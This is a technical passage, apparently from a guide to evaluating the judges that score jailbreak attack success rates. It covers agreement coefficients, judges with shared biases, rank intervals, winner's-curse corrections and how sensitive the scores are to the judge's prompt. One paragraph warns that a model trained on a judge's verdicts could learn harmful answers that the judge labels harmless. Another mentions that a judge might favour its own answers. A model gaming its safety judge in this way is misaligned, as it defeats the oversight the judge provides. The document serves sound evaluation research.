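Both judges rank the systems in the same order, so tau and rho are both 1. Judge 1 flags 15% of responses and judge 2 flags 30%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.70, or 64%. If judge 2 flags everything that judge 1 flags and 150 more, the judges agree on 850 of the 1,000 labels and kappa is 0.58. If their flags overlap only as often as chance predicts within each system, they agree on 660 labels and kappa is 0.06. Tau and rho are still 1 in the second case, even though the judges agree only slightly more than chance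 predicts, and only because both flag E more often than A.

When successes are rare, the share of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement, because nearly all the matches are responses that both judges label harmless. Suppose two judges each flag 20 of 1,000 responses, and only 4 responses are flagged by both. They agree on 96.8% of labels, but chance would produce 96.1% agreement, so kappa is 0.18. Reporting that only 4 of each judge's 20 flags match the other's shows the problem without a coefficient.

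Like precision, kappa depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.85 against correct labels if the true ASR is 40%, 0.56 if it is 4% and 0.25 if it is 1%. It therefore makes little sense to apply one threshold for a "good" kappa to tests with different ASRs.

Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two judges, missing labels and graded scores. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

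$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For two judges and two labels, D_o is the share of responses on which the judges disagree, and D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from their pooled labels differ. Because of this pooling, alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, whereas kappa uses each judge's own rate to calculate chance agreement. In the example where judge 2 flags twice as many responses, alpha is 0.57 and 0.03, compared with 0.58 and 0.06 for kappa.

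On a graded scale, alpha can weight disagreements by their size. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model ratings, from 1 to 3, of summaries of survey comments. One model's ratings matched the human ones 79% of the time. Kappa was 0.41. Alpha was 0.42 when every mismatch counted the same and 0.60 when larger mismatches counted more. Rho, which measures only whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, was 0.62. The paper describes it as a check on whether there was enough data, which rho can't show.

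### Responses or systems?

Kappa and alpha, as used above, measure item-level agreement, meaning agreement on individual responses. Tau between two rankings of systems measures system-level agreement. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) defines system-level agreement in the usual way, by combining a judge's verdicts into one score per system, ranking the systems by score, and calculating tau against a reference ranking.

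Correlations can also be item-level. Write x_ij and z_ij for the scores that two judges give to system i's response to request j. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish

$$r_{\text{system}}=\operatorname{Corr}_i\left(\bar x_i,\bar z_i\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{item}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{Corr}_i\left(x_{ij},z_{ij}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the M requests. The item-level version ranks the systems separately on each request and averages the correlations. It suits graded scores better than success labels. If five systems each have an ASR of 5% and their outcomes are independent, all five refuse 77% of the requests, and the correlation on those requests is undefined.

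System-level agreement is often higher than agreement on individual responses because averaging over many responses cancels out mistakes that are equally likely on every system. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) cite a tau of 0.90 but a kappa of only 0.52 between two sets of human labels for the same search results. Across the many automatic labelling methods compared in *Judging the Judges* (2025), tau varied little while kappa varied much more.

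A judge can also label most responses correctly but rank systems in the wrong order, if its mistakes are concentrated on one system. In the earlier example, the judge had false-positive rates of 2% and 6% on two systems and reversed their order. If each system supplies half of the responses, that judge still labels 96% of them correctly and has a kappa of 0.61.

Which level matters depends on how testers will use the judge:

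| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Would another judge put these systems in the same order? | Tau or rho between the systems' rates |
| Would another judge label this response the same way? | Kappa or alpha over responses |
| Would another judge report the same ASR? | The difference between the two rates |

A developer who uses a judge to pick out harmful responses for training needs item-level agreement, because a judge can have a perfect tau and still flag the wrong responses. For a leaderboard, the relevant measure is system-level agreement. A developer who has promised an ASR below 5% needs the measure in the third row, because a judge that doubles every rate can have a tau of 1 and still put a passing model above the limit.

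Kappa and tau also need different data. A thousand independent responses from five systems are enough to estimate a kappa of 0.58 to within about 0.06. Tau compares rankings of systems, so the same responses give it only five items to rank, and if the judges order just one pair differently, the p-value rises to 0.083.

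## What does high agreement between judges establish?

The most data on this question comes from research on search engines. To score a search system, researchers label how relevant its results are to a set of queries, and several teams have tested whether language models can replace people as labellers. In the earlier results that Arabzadeh and Clarke review, the tau between system rankings based on model labels and those based on human labels was usually above 0.85. Agreement on the labels themselves was much lower, with a kappa between 0.07 and 0.49 in one study of yes-or-no labels.

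*Judging the Judges* compares 42 sets of model labels for the same 4,423 pairs of query and passage, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Tau with the human ranking was between 0.83 and 0.95, and above 0.85 for 39 of the 42 sets. Kappa was between 0.06 and 0.29. These are some of the results:

| Labels from | Average label | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | | |
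| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, scoring four criteria | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, UMBRELA prompt | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

The two Llama judges had the highest taus, although one gave labels about half as high as people's and the other about 60% higher. GPT-4o had the highest kappa of the 42, but it ranked the systems slightly less well than GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed with people's little more than would be expected by chance. The kappas are low partly because the labels use a four-point scale, and a label that is one step off counts as a full disagreement. The best kappa rose to 0.42 when the labels only separated irrelevant passages from all others.

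Models often give higher grades than people, but not always. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite a study of UMBRELA, a labelling tool, in which the model labelled 3,063 documents perfectly relevant and people labelled 2,429. But in *Judging the Judges*, 23 of the 42 sets of model labels, including the UMBRELA set in the table, had more documents marked irrelevant than the human labels did.

### Why the order survives bad labels

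A judge that is equally strict with every system leaves their order unchanged, and averaging over many responses cancels most of its random mistakes. Even a very poor judge can therefore rank systems correctly if the test is large enough. Suppose a judge correctly labels only 60% of harmful responses and 60% of harmless ones, and an attack has true success rates of 40% against one system and 20% against another. The judge will report about 48% and 44%, and its kappa against correct labels is 0.17. It puts the two systems in the right order about 70% of the time with 100 responses per system, about 96% with 1,000, and almost always with 5,000, although its accuracy on each response hasn't changed. A high tau can therefore come from a large test or from wide gaps between the systems, and doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

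### Where the 0.9 threshold comes from

Researchers often treat a tau of 0.9 as good enough. Arabzadeh and Clarke derive this threshold from Voorhees's comparison, mentioned earlier, which ranked systems in TREC-6, a search evaluation campaign, using two sets of human labels and found a tau of 0.8956. They argue that replacing people with a model could be acceptable if it changes the ranking no more than replacing one group of people with another does.

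A tau threshold of 0.9 is a reasonable starting point, but one comparison is weak evidence for a general rule, and the same tau means different things depending on how many systems are ranked. With five systems, only perfect agreement exceeds 0.9, because one reversed pair lowers tau to 0.8. With ten systems, tau stays above 0.9 with up to two of the 45 pairs reversed. With 30 systems, there are 435 pairs, and the judge could completely reverse the order of the top five and still have a tau of 0.95.

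Meeting the threshold also gives no evidence about systems that were not in the comparison. *Judging the Judges* describes an experiment by Clarke and Dietz, who built a search system using the same approach as the model judging it. The system consistently scored higher with the model's labels than with human ones. No one could have predicted this from a tau calculated on older systems.

### Agreement among people as a yardstick

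Voorhees's comparison suggests asking, more generally, whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models this way. The models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three trained annotators scored the same answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. Han and colleagues then calculated each model's average kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the kappas between the annotators, which averaged 0.801:

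$$z=\frac{\kappa_{\text{model}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human kappas. They called 23 models "human-like" because z was between −1 and 1. Another four had a z above 1, meaning that they agreed with people unusually well, so 27 models reached the top tier.

The count of 27 is not very reliable, because σ is calculated from only three values, one for each pair of the three annotators. If those pairs had happened to agree almost equally well, σ would have been close to zero and hardly any model would have counted as human-like. The count also depends on the cutoff for z. The top tier would have had 18 models with a limit of 0.5 and 33 with a limit of 1.96. The published z-scores also don't quite follow the formula. Llama-3.3-70B has a z of +0.18, even though its kappa of 0.786 is below the human average.

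Correlation alone is not enough in principle to validate a judge, as Han and colleagues conclude, because a judge that always scores too low can still have a perfect correlation. Their results don't demonstrate this, however, because the 27 models in the top tier are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations. Raising the first threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same models.

A fairer comparison leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted one does. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test, from 2025, formalizes this idea. It avoids the common mistake of comparing a model's agreement with a panel's average to the agreement between two individuals. The average is less noisy than one person's scores, so almost any competent judge will correlate better with it than with an individual's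 scores.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) compares a model judge's agreement with managers to the managers' agreement with each other. Sixteen managers and the judge rated business advice for ten scenarios on four criteria, from 1 to 5. The judge's rho with the average manager was 0.715, while the mean rho between two managers was 0.158. If all pairs of managers were equally correlated, one manager would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still much higher than that, but the gap is smaller than the paper suggests.

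When people agree this little, matching a typical person is also an easy standard to meet. The judge's ratings averaged 3.53 and the managers' 4.58, and only 57.5% of the judge's ratings were within one point of the managers' average.

### How the spread of scores changes the coefficient

The correlation between a judge's scores and human scores depends on how large the judge's errors are relative to the differences between the items. Suppose a judge's scores equal the human ones plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.89. If nearly all the items are good and the human scores have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size.

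Ozturk Birim and colleagues use this effect to explain a low correlation between their judge and the managers. Rho was 0.53 for how actionable the advice was, but about 0.9 for the quality of the justification and for keeping to the constraints. They attribute the low value to scores near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare. This may be true of the judge's scores, which averaged 4.10 for actionability and at most 3.50 for the other criteria. But the managers' scores were near the top for all four criteria, averaging 4.61 for actionability and 4.66 for keeping to the constraints, where rho was 0.898. The low value could also be due to chance, because with only ten scenarios an approximate 95% interval around 0.53 runs from −0.15 to 0.87.

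The same effect makes agreement on attack success rates hard to compare across studies. The same two judges' scores may correlate strongly across systems with rates from 0% to 80%, but weakly across systems with rates below 5%.

### High agreement and type I errors

Arawjo tested whether high agreement makes it safe to run significance tests on a judge's raw scores. In simulations with 1 to 5 rating scales, type I errors were most common when agreement between judge and humans was about 0.80 to 0.90, and their rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This held for weighted kappa, which counts larger mismatches more heavily, and for the intraclass correlation, a similar coefficient. On continuous scores, the type I error rate rose steadily with the correlation.

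This sounds paradoxical, but a simple model reproduces it. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 requests, and human scores have the same average for both, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two systems' answers. A judge adds random noise to every score and a small constant bias to the scores of one system. The type I error rates of a paired test are then:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Correlation with human scores | No bias | Bias of 0.05 | Bias of 0.2 |
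|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 5% | 6% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 5% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 5% | 11% | 82% |

A noisy judge has low agreement with people, but its noise also makes its bias harder to detect with the test. Reducing the noise improves agreement, but it also makes the bias more likely to show up in the test as a difference between the systems. The bias has little effect on the agreement coefficient. With noise of 0.5, removing a bias of 0.2 would raise the correlation only from 0.891 to 0.894.

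The table also shows how much the result depends on the bias. In Arawjo's simulations, as in this model, a judge without bias had a type I error rate of about 5% at every level of agreement. A judge that inflates both systems' scores equally causes no problem either, because the bias cancels in the difference. Agreement between 0.80 and 0.90 is therefore not risky for every judge, and Arawjo notes that the peak moves from one agreement measure to another. More generally, an agreement coefficient cannot rule out a bias large enough to make a test's result misleading.

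Success labels are somewhat safer because a judge can favour one system only by mislabelling responses, which lowers kappa. Higher kappa reduced type I errors in Arawjo's simulations, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. If half of all responses are harmful, a judge with that kappa can mislabel 9.5% of all responses. If those mistakes are all false positives on one of two equally vulnerable systems, that system's measured attack success rate will be 19 points higher than the other's.

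Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, in which six language models from six providers rated 860 student essays on four topics. Their average rating had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a random sample. A test on the models' ratings found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low. The example shows that real judges can have biases large enough to create a false finding, but not how often this happens, because Arawjo chose topics whose human scores were nearly equal.

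### When judges share their mistakes

Averaging six judges didn't help in that example because their biases partly overlapped. The possibility of shared bias is the main objection to using agreement between judges as evidence of accuracy.

Suppose an attack obtains 50 harmful answers in 1,000. Two judges each flag 45 of them and 80 harmless answers, so each measures an ASR of 12.5% when the true rate is 5%. If they flag the same answers, their kappa is 1. If their mistakes are independent, it is about 0.29. The judges are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference in kappa reflects only how much their mistakes overlap.

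A majority vote among three such judges would lower the reported rate to about 6.8% if their mistakes were independent, but would leave it at 12.5% if they all made the same mistakes. Judges whose mistakes are independent agree less often but give a better estimate together, so testers who choose a panel for its high agreement may be choosing judges with the same weaknesses.

There is evidence that language models share some weaknesses. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite a finding by Alaofi and colleagues that many models tend to label a passage as relevant if it contains the words of the query. According to *Judging the Judges*, this happened even when the rest of the passage was random words. Judges of jailbreaks could have a similar problem with responses that repeat a harmful request without answering it, although the search studies don't test this. Arabzadeh and Clarke also cite evidence that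 model judges can favour search systems that use language models to rank results.

Judges of different kinds, such as a trained classifier and a language model with a rubric, may share fewer mistakes than judges of the same kind, but checking this requires correct labels. Human annotators can also share mistakes if they all follow the same flawed instructions.

### When the right order is enough

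If testers only want a ranking, it may not matter that a judge doubles every rate or mislabels many responses. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this argument some support in *ShallowDefend*, for which they trained models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They report that judges disagreed on a substantial fraction of individual responses, but that their defence kept its lead under all six judges.

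Their gaps were mostly large. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of safe responses rose from about 60% to at least 90%, so the ASR fell from about 40% to at most 10%. If a judge has 90% sensitivity on both versions and a 2% false-positive rate on the undefended one, its false-positive rate on the defended version would have to exceed 31% for it to score that version as less safe. If the true ASRs were 12% and 10%, a false-positive rate of 4% on the safer version would be enough.

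An imperfect judge's ranking of systems is fairly reliable when their attack success rates are far apart, particularly if different kinds of judges agree on it. When the rates are close, agreement between judges is weak evidence for the ranking, because a small shared bias could determine the order.

A judge can also become less reliable on new systems if developers train them on its verdicts. Ma and colleagues warn that the judge's errors then carry over into the model. The model could learn to give harmful answers that this judge labels harmless, and other judges with the same weakness would agree. Human labels on a random sample of the new system's responses would reveal the problem, but a high tau on older systems would not.

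## How do you test whether the ordering of systems has changed?

A ranking of systems by attack success rate can raise three questions: whether system A is more vulnerable than system B, which positions A could hold given the data, and whether a new judge or procedure has changed the order. The paired tests described earlier address the first question, but a test of Kendall's tau against zero doesn't address any of the three.

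A significance test on Kendall's tau can only reject the null hypothesis that two rankings are unrelated. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, ranked 15 models under three wordings of the same task. On one quality measure, the tau between two of the rankings was 0.467, so 28 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Some models moved by as many as ten places. Every tau in the study was still significantly above zero.

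### Which positions could a system hold?

Suppose testers run an attack on four systems, using the same 400 requests and one attempt each. The attack succeeds on 25% of requests against A, 22% against B, 19% against C and 8% against D. Position 1 is the most vulnerable. These invented results differ within each pair as follows:

| Pair | Success against first only | Success against second only | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Simultaneous interval (points) |
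|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 38 | 26 | 3 | 2.0 | −2.3 to 8.3 |
| A and C | 44 | 20 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 11.2 |
| B and C | 38 | 26 | 3 | 2.0 | −2.3 to 8.3 |
| A and D | 76 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 | 11.4 to 22.6 |
| B and D | 66 | 10 | 14 | 2.1 | 8.6 to 19.4 |
| C and D | 56 | 12 | 11 | 2.0 | 5.8 to 16.2 |

One way to test the ordering is to bootstrap the 400 requests, keeping the four outcomes for each request together, and rank the systems in each resample. A comes first in about 93% of resamples and B in nearly all the others. B comes second in about 87%, and D is almost always last. Cutting off the most extreme 2.5% of each system's positions at each end leaves positions 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B, 2 to 3 for C and 4 for D.

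Resampling each system's results separately would lose the benefit of the shared requests, and A would have the higher attack success rate in only about 84% of resamples. Either way, the percentage describes how often data like these would put A ahead if the observed rates were the true ones, not the probability that A really is more vulnerable.

The other method starts from the differences. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, use an approach that Mogstad and colleagues published in 2024. It first calculates an interval for every pairwise difference, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values at once in 95% of samples:

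$$(\hat p_j-\hat p_k)\pm c\,SE_{jk}.$$

Bonferroni's correction for six pairs gives c = 2.64, the value used in the last column of the table. Avelar Menendez and colleagues get a slightly smaller c by simulation. They simulate the errors in all the differences together many times, record the largest error in each simulation, measured in standard errors, and take the 95th percentile of these as c. For four systems whose differences all have the same standard error, c is about 2.57.

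The next step is to count. If the interval for a pair excludes zero, the data settle the order of that pair. Among M systems, the rank interval for system j runs from

$$1+\#\{\text{systems clearly above } j\}\quad\text{to}\quad M-\#\{\text{systems clearly below } j\}.$$

No system is clearly above A, and C and D are clearly below it, so A's rank interval is 1 to 2. B's is 1 to 3, because only D is clearly separated from it. C's is 2 to 3, and D's is 4. If all six difference intervals contain the true differences, every clearly separated pair is in the right order and all four rank intervals are correct, so the 95% guarantee for the differences also holds for the ranks. If testers care only about A's rank, they need just the three intervals that involve A, and c falls to 2.39.

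Rank intervals are often wide even with a lot of data. Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to about 140,000 human votes comparing chatbots, using ten of the models. For mathematical prompts, the model ranked first could have held any position from 1 to 7.

### Ties and near-ties

In the example, the bootstrap and the pairwise method gave the same rank intervals, but their intervals can differ a lot if some systems are equally vulnerable. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated leaderboards with 10 or 30 models. The bootstrap intervals contained the true position 98.4% of the time on average when there were no ties, and 66.1% when there were.

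The bootstrap fails because it treats the observed gaps as real. If ten systems are equally vulnerable, one still comes first in the data, and it will rarely come tenth in a resample. Neuhof and Benjamini count an interval as correct only if it contains every position that the tied systems share, here all ten. The bootstrap would score better under a looser definition that required only one of those positions. But a reader will take "position 1 to 3" to mean that the system is more vulnerable than most of the others, which would be false here.

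Their own method uses paired tests. For each system, it tests whether each of the others is above it, applies Holm's correction at half the error rate, and counts the significant results. It then repeats this to test whether each is below it. Coverage averaged 98.4% with ties and 99.9% without, so the method is cautious. The guarantee applies to each system's interval separately, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole ranking.

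A bootstrap can also handle ties if it draws fewer requests than the test contains. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) draw m = N^0.9 of N tasks, rounded down. The smaller resamples are noisier, so only large gaps decide the order. For the 400 requests in the example, m is 219, and A now comes first in about 86% of resamples.

Xu and colleagues report 80% intervals, which leave out 10% at each end. With the ordinary bootstrap, 80% intervals would give each of the four systems a single position, as if the data had established the full order. With 219 requests per resample, the 80% intervals for the systems' positions are 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 3 and 4, the same as the 95% intervals from the pairwise method.

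They also group systems into tiers, adding systems from the top down for as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one position. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, the top tier had 13 of 173 systems. It would have had 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. Two systems in the same tier can still be distinguishable. In the four-system example, A, B and C would form one tier because their intervals all include position 2, although the pairwise interval separates A from C.

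Dalerci and colleagues counted how many of the 38 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of 39 models could be told apart. Depending on the task, they found between 1 and 7 such pairs (2.6% to 18.4%). They counted a pair only if the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap, so a paired test would probably have separated more.

The result also depends on what counts as one observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) used a test of factual knowledge with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, which gives 570,000 results for each of 15 models. When they treated every result as a separate observation, they could clearly distinguish the models. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, several rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both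 analyses. In a safety test, categories of harm could take the place of subjects. If the claim is about harms that the test didn't include, the number of categories limits the precision, however many requests each category has.

With enough data, even differences too small to matter become statistically significant. The same paper suggests testing whether a difference exceeds a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points. With that margin, A and C in the example are no longer separated, because the interval for their difference starts at 0.8 points, below the margin. The rank intervals for A, B and C all become 1 to 3.

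A wide rank interval can mean that systems are nearly equal or that the test was too small, and the intervals for the differences help distinguish the two. The interval for A and B includes a gap of 8 points, so the test hasn't shown that they are similar. If the observed gap stayed at 3 points, the test would need about 1,230 requests for the simultaneous interval to exclude zero.

### Why the top system's score is too good

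The top score in a ranking is also too good on average, because a system is more likely to come first if chance improved its measured score. The same bias affects the score of an attack's best setting, and economists call it the winner's curse. On a safety leaderboard, the top system has the lowest attack success rate, so its published rate tends to be too low.

Suppose ten systems all have a true ASR of 10%, and testers measure each on a different set of 400 requests. The standard error is 1.5 points, and the lowest of the ten measured rates averages just under 8%. If the systems share the same requests and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, their measured rates tend to rise and fall together, and the lowest averages about 8.4%. In both cases, a new test of the system with the lowest rate would average 10%, which could look as if the system had become less safe.

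Xu and colleagues estimate this bias from the same small resamples. In each resample they find the system that takes position k and subtract its score on the full test from its score in the resample. They average this excess over B resamples and scale it down, because the full test is less noisy:

$$\hat b(k)=\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\text{resample score}-\text{full score}\right)_{k,b}.$$

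They then subtract b̂(k) from the published score at position k. On 14 benchmarks, none of them a test of attacks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The largest correction was on a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models, and the smallest was on one with 988 tasks and 63 models.

The two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The correction is uncertain, because a robustness check in the paper gave a value between 1.12 and 1.20 points.

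To test the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was 2.38 points too high on average before the correction and off by 0.73 points afterwards. In a simulation where they knew the true scores, the bias fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. Their theory assumes that systems are either exactly tied or clearly apart, and they warn that the correction may be too small or too large when the gaps between systems are about the size of the noise.

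Testers who can run more requests can instead score the winner again on new ones, as they would for an attack's best setting. Selection matters little when one system is far ahead. In the four-system example, D leads by 11 points, which is more than five standard errors, so its 8% needs almost no correction.

### A changed gap and a reversed order

To find out whether a second judge changes the order, testers should give both judges the same saved responses. Write a₁ᵢ and b₁ᵢ for judge 1's labels of A's and B's responses to request i, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a₂ᵢ and b₂ᵢ for judge 2's. The change in the gap on that request is

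$$c_i=(a_{1i}-b_{1i})-(a_{2i}-b_{2i}).$$

The average of these values, c̄, is the gap between A and B under judge 1 minus the gap under judge 2. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the cᵢ divided by √n, and the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\bar c}{s_c/\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose judge 1 is the judge from the four-system example, and judge 2 gives A a lower rate than B:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
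|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 20% |
| B | 22% | 23% |
| Gap, A minus B (points) | 3 | −3 |
| 95% interval for the gap (points) | −0.9 to 6.9 | −6.9 to 0.9 |

The judges disagree about 40 of A's responses: judge 1 alone flags 30 and judge 2 alone flags 10. They disagree about 32 of B's responses, with 14 flagged only by judge 1 and 18 only by judge 2. The gap between A and B changes by 6 points from one judge to the other. If no request appears in both groups of disagreements, the standard error of that change is 2.1 points, which gives an interval of 1.9 to 10.1 and a p-value of 0.004.

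The judges clearly disagree about the size of the gap between A and B, but that doesn't show that they rank the systems differently. Both intervals in the table include zero, so A could be slightly more vulnerable under both judges, or B could be.

The gap between two systems can also change from one judge to another while their order stays the same. As shown earlier, a judge with the same error rates on every system shrinks every gap by the same factor. If two judges shrink gaps by different factors, then with enough requests the change in the gap will be significant for every pair of systems that differ, even though both judges rank the systems identically.

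To claim a reversal, testers need an interval entirely above zero under one judge and entirely below zero under the other. They don't need to correct for testing twice. If there is no true reversal, a false claim requires at least one of the 95% intervals to lie entirely on the wrong side of zero. This can happen in two ways, each with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the type I error rate is at most 5%. Four systems form six pairs, and using 2.64 instead of 1.96 in all the intervals keeps the total error rate to at most 5%.

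This is a strict standard. With standard errors of 2 points, each gap must be at least 3.9 points from zero, so the gap has to change by nearly 8 points, about twice what a significant change requires. To show that the order held, both intervals must exclude zero on the same side; failing to show a reversal isn't enough. If either interval includes zero, the order is unresolved under that judge.

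Testing each system's score separately isn't enough to show that the ordering has changed, because only a change in the gaps between scores can alter it. Dalerci and colleagues compared rankings with and without their own private datasets and found that 30 of 39 models' summarisation scores changed significantly, but scores can all rise or fall together without changing the order.

If the attack procedure changes instead of the judge, testers usually need new responses. They can still run both procedures on the same requests and use the same formula, but the standard error will then also reflect randomness in the responses. A new set of requests can reorder the systems even if nothing else changes. If the rates in the four-system example were the true ones, the rankings from two independent sets of 400 requests would have an average tau of about 0.92. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and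 colleagues, 2026) found that for six of seven language model judges, the "safest" of four models kept that position in only 39% to 85% of resamples, before the researchers changed anything.

### Twelve wordings of one judge's prompt

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the responses and the judge model fixed and varied only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the same 400 requests from HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers under 12 prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm. Zhang left out the 4.6% of verdicts that the software couldn't read.

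| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

The 95% interval for DeepSeek's swing is 20.4 to 28.7 points. Rewording with the same structure and persona choice moved its rate by up to 20.1 points. The third wording gave the highest rate in all four combinations for every model except MiniMax, so some phrasings seem to make the judge stricter in general.

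Most of this effect comes from one type of request. Rates for the 100 copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, but no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the test, so it can account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average rate over all six models changed. A tester interested in cybercrime, where rates moved by 3.5 points, has much less reason to worry about the wording.

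The judge's strictness changed for most models together, so the order of the models changed much less than their rates. Tau between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.89, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so two prompts ordered about 0.8 of those pairs differently on average. DeepSeek had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax had the lowest rate or tied for it.

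The least stable pair was GLM-5 and Sonnet, whose order reversed in 83.6% of bootstrap resamples. Zhang counted a resample as a reversal if at least two of the 12 prompts put the models in opposite orders, however small the gaps, so using more prompts makes a reversal more likely. GPT-4.1 had a higher rate than MiniMax under 11 prompts and the same rate under the other, yet this pair counts as reversed in 51.5% of resamples. The tie is probably responsible, since resampling breaks it in MiniMax's favor about half the time. The 51.5% figure doesn't fit the paper's statement that MiniMax's position was stable, with reversals in at most 1% of resamples.

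By the stricter standard above, the published rates don't establish a reversal between GLM-5 and Sonnet. GLM-5's rate was higher under nine prompts, by up to 7.2 points, and Sonnet's was higher under two, by 1.8 and 0.2 points. The 1.8-point gap is about seven requests, and it would be significant only if the two models' outcomes differed on no more than about a dozen requests. That is unlikely because each model had roughly 60 harmful responses.

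The size of the gap probably did change. The highest and lowest gaps across the 12 prompts, 7.2 and −1.8, are 9 points apart, which is more than two standard errors even if we treat the four rates as independent. But some of that difference comes from picking the extremes. Sonnet was also the judge, and any tendency to favour its own answers could have varied with the wording.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. The paper therefore concludes that benchmarks are under-specified rather than wrong. The study used one main judge and one response per request. In a supplementary experiment with three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs in 15. That experiment gave different wordings to different judges, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the judge.

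Large effects are more likely to keep their direction when the procedure changes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more effective one defence appeared when evaluators gave it information that no deployed defence would have. In four comparisons, this advantage was between 33 and 60 points. When the researchers collected the data again in a single campaign, it was between 23 and 49 points, and its direction was the same in all four. Even the smallest advantage was far larger than the differences that decided the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet.
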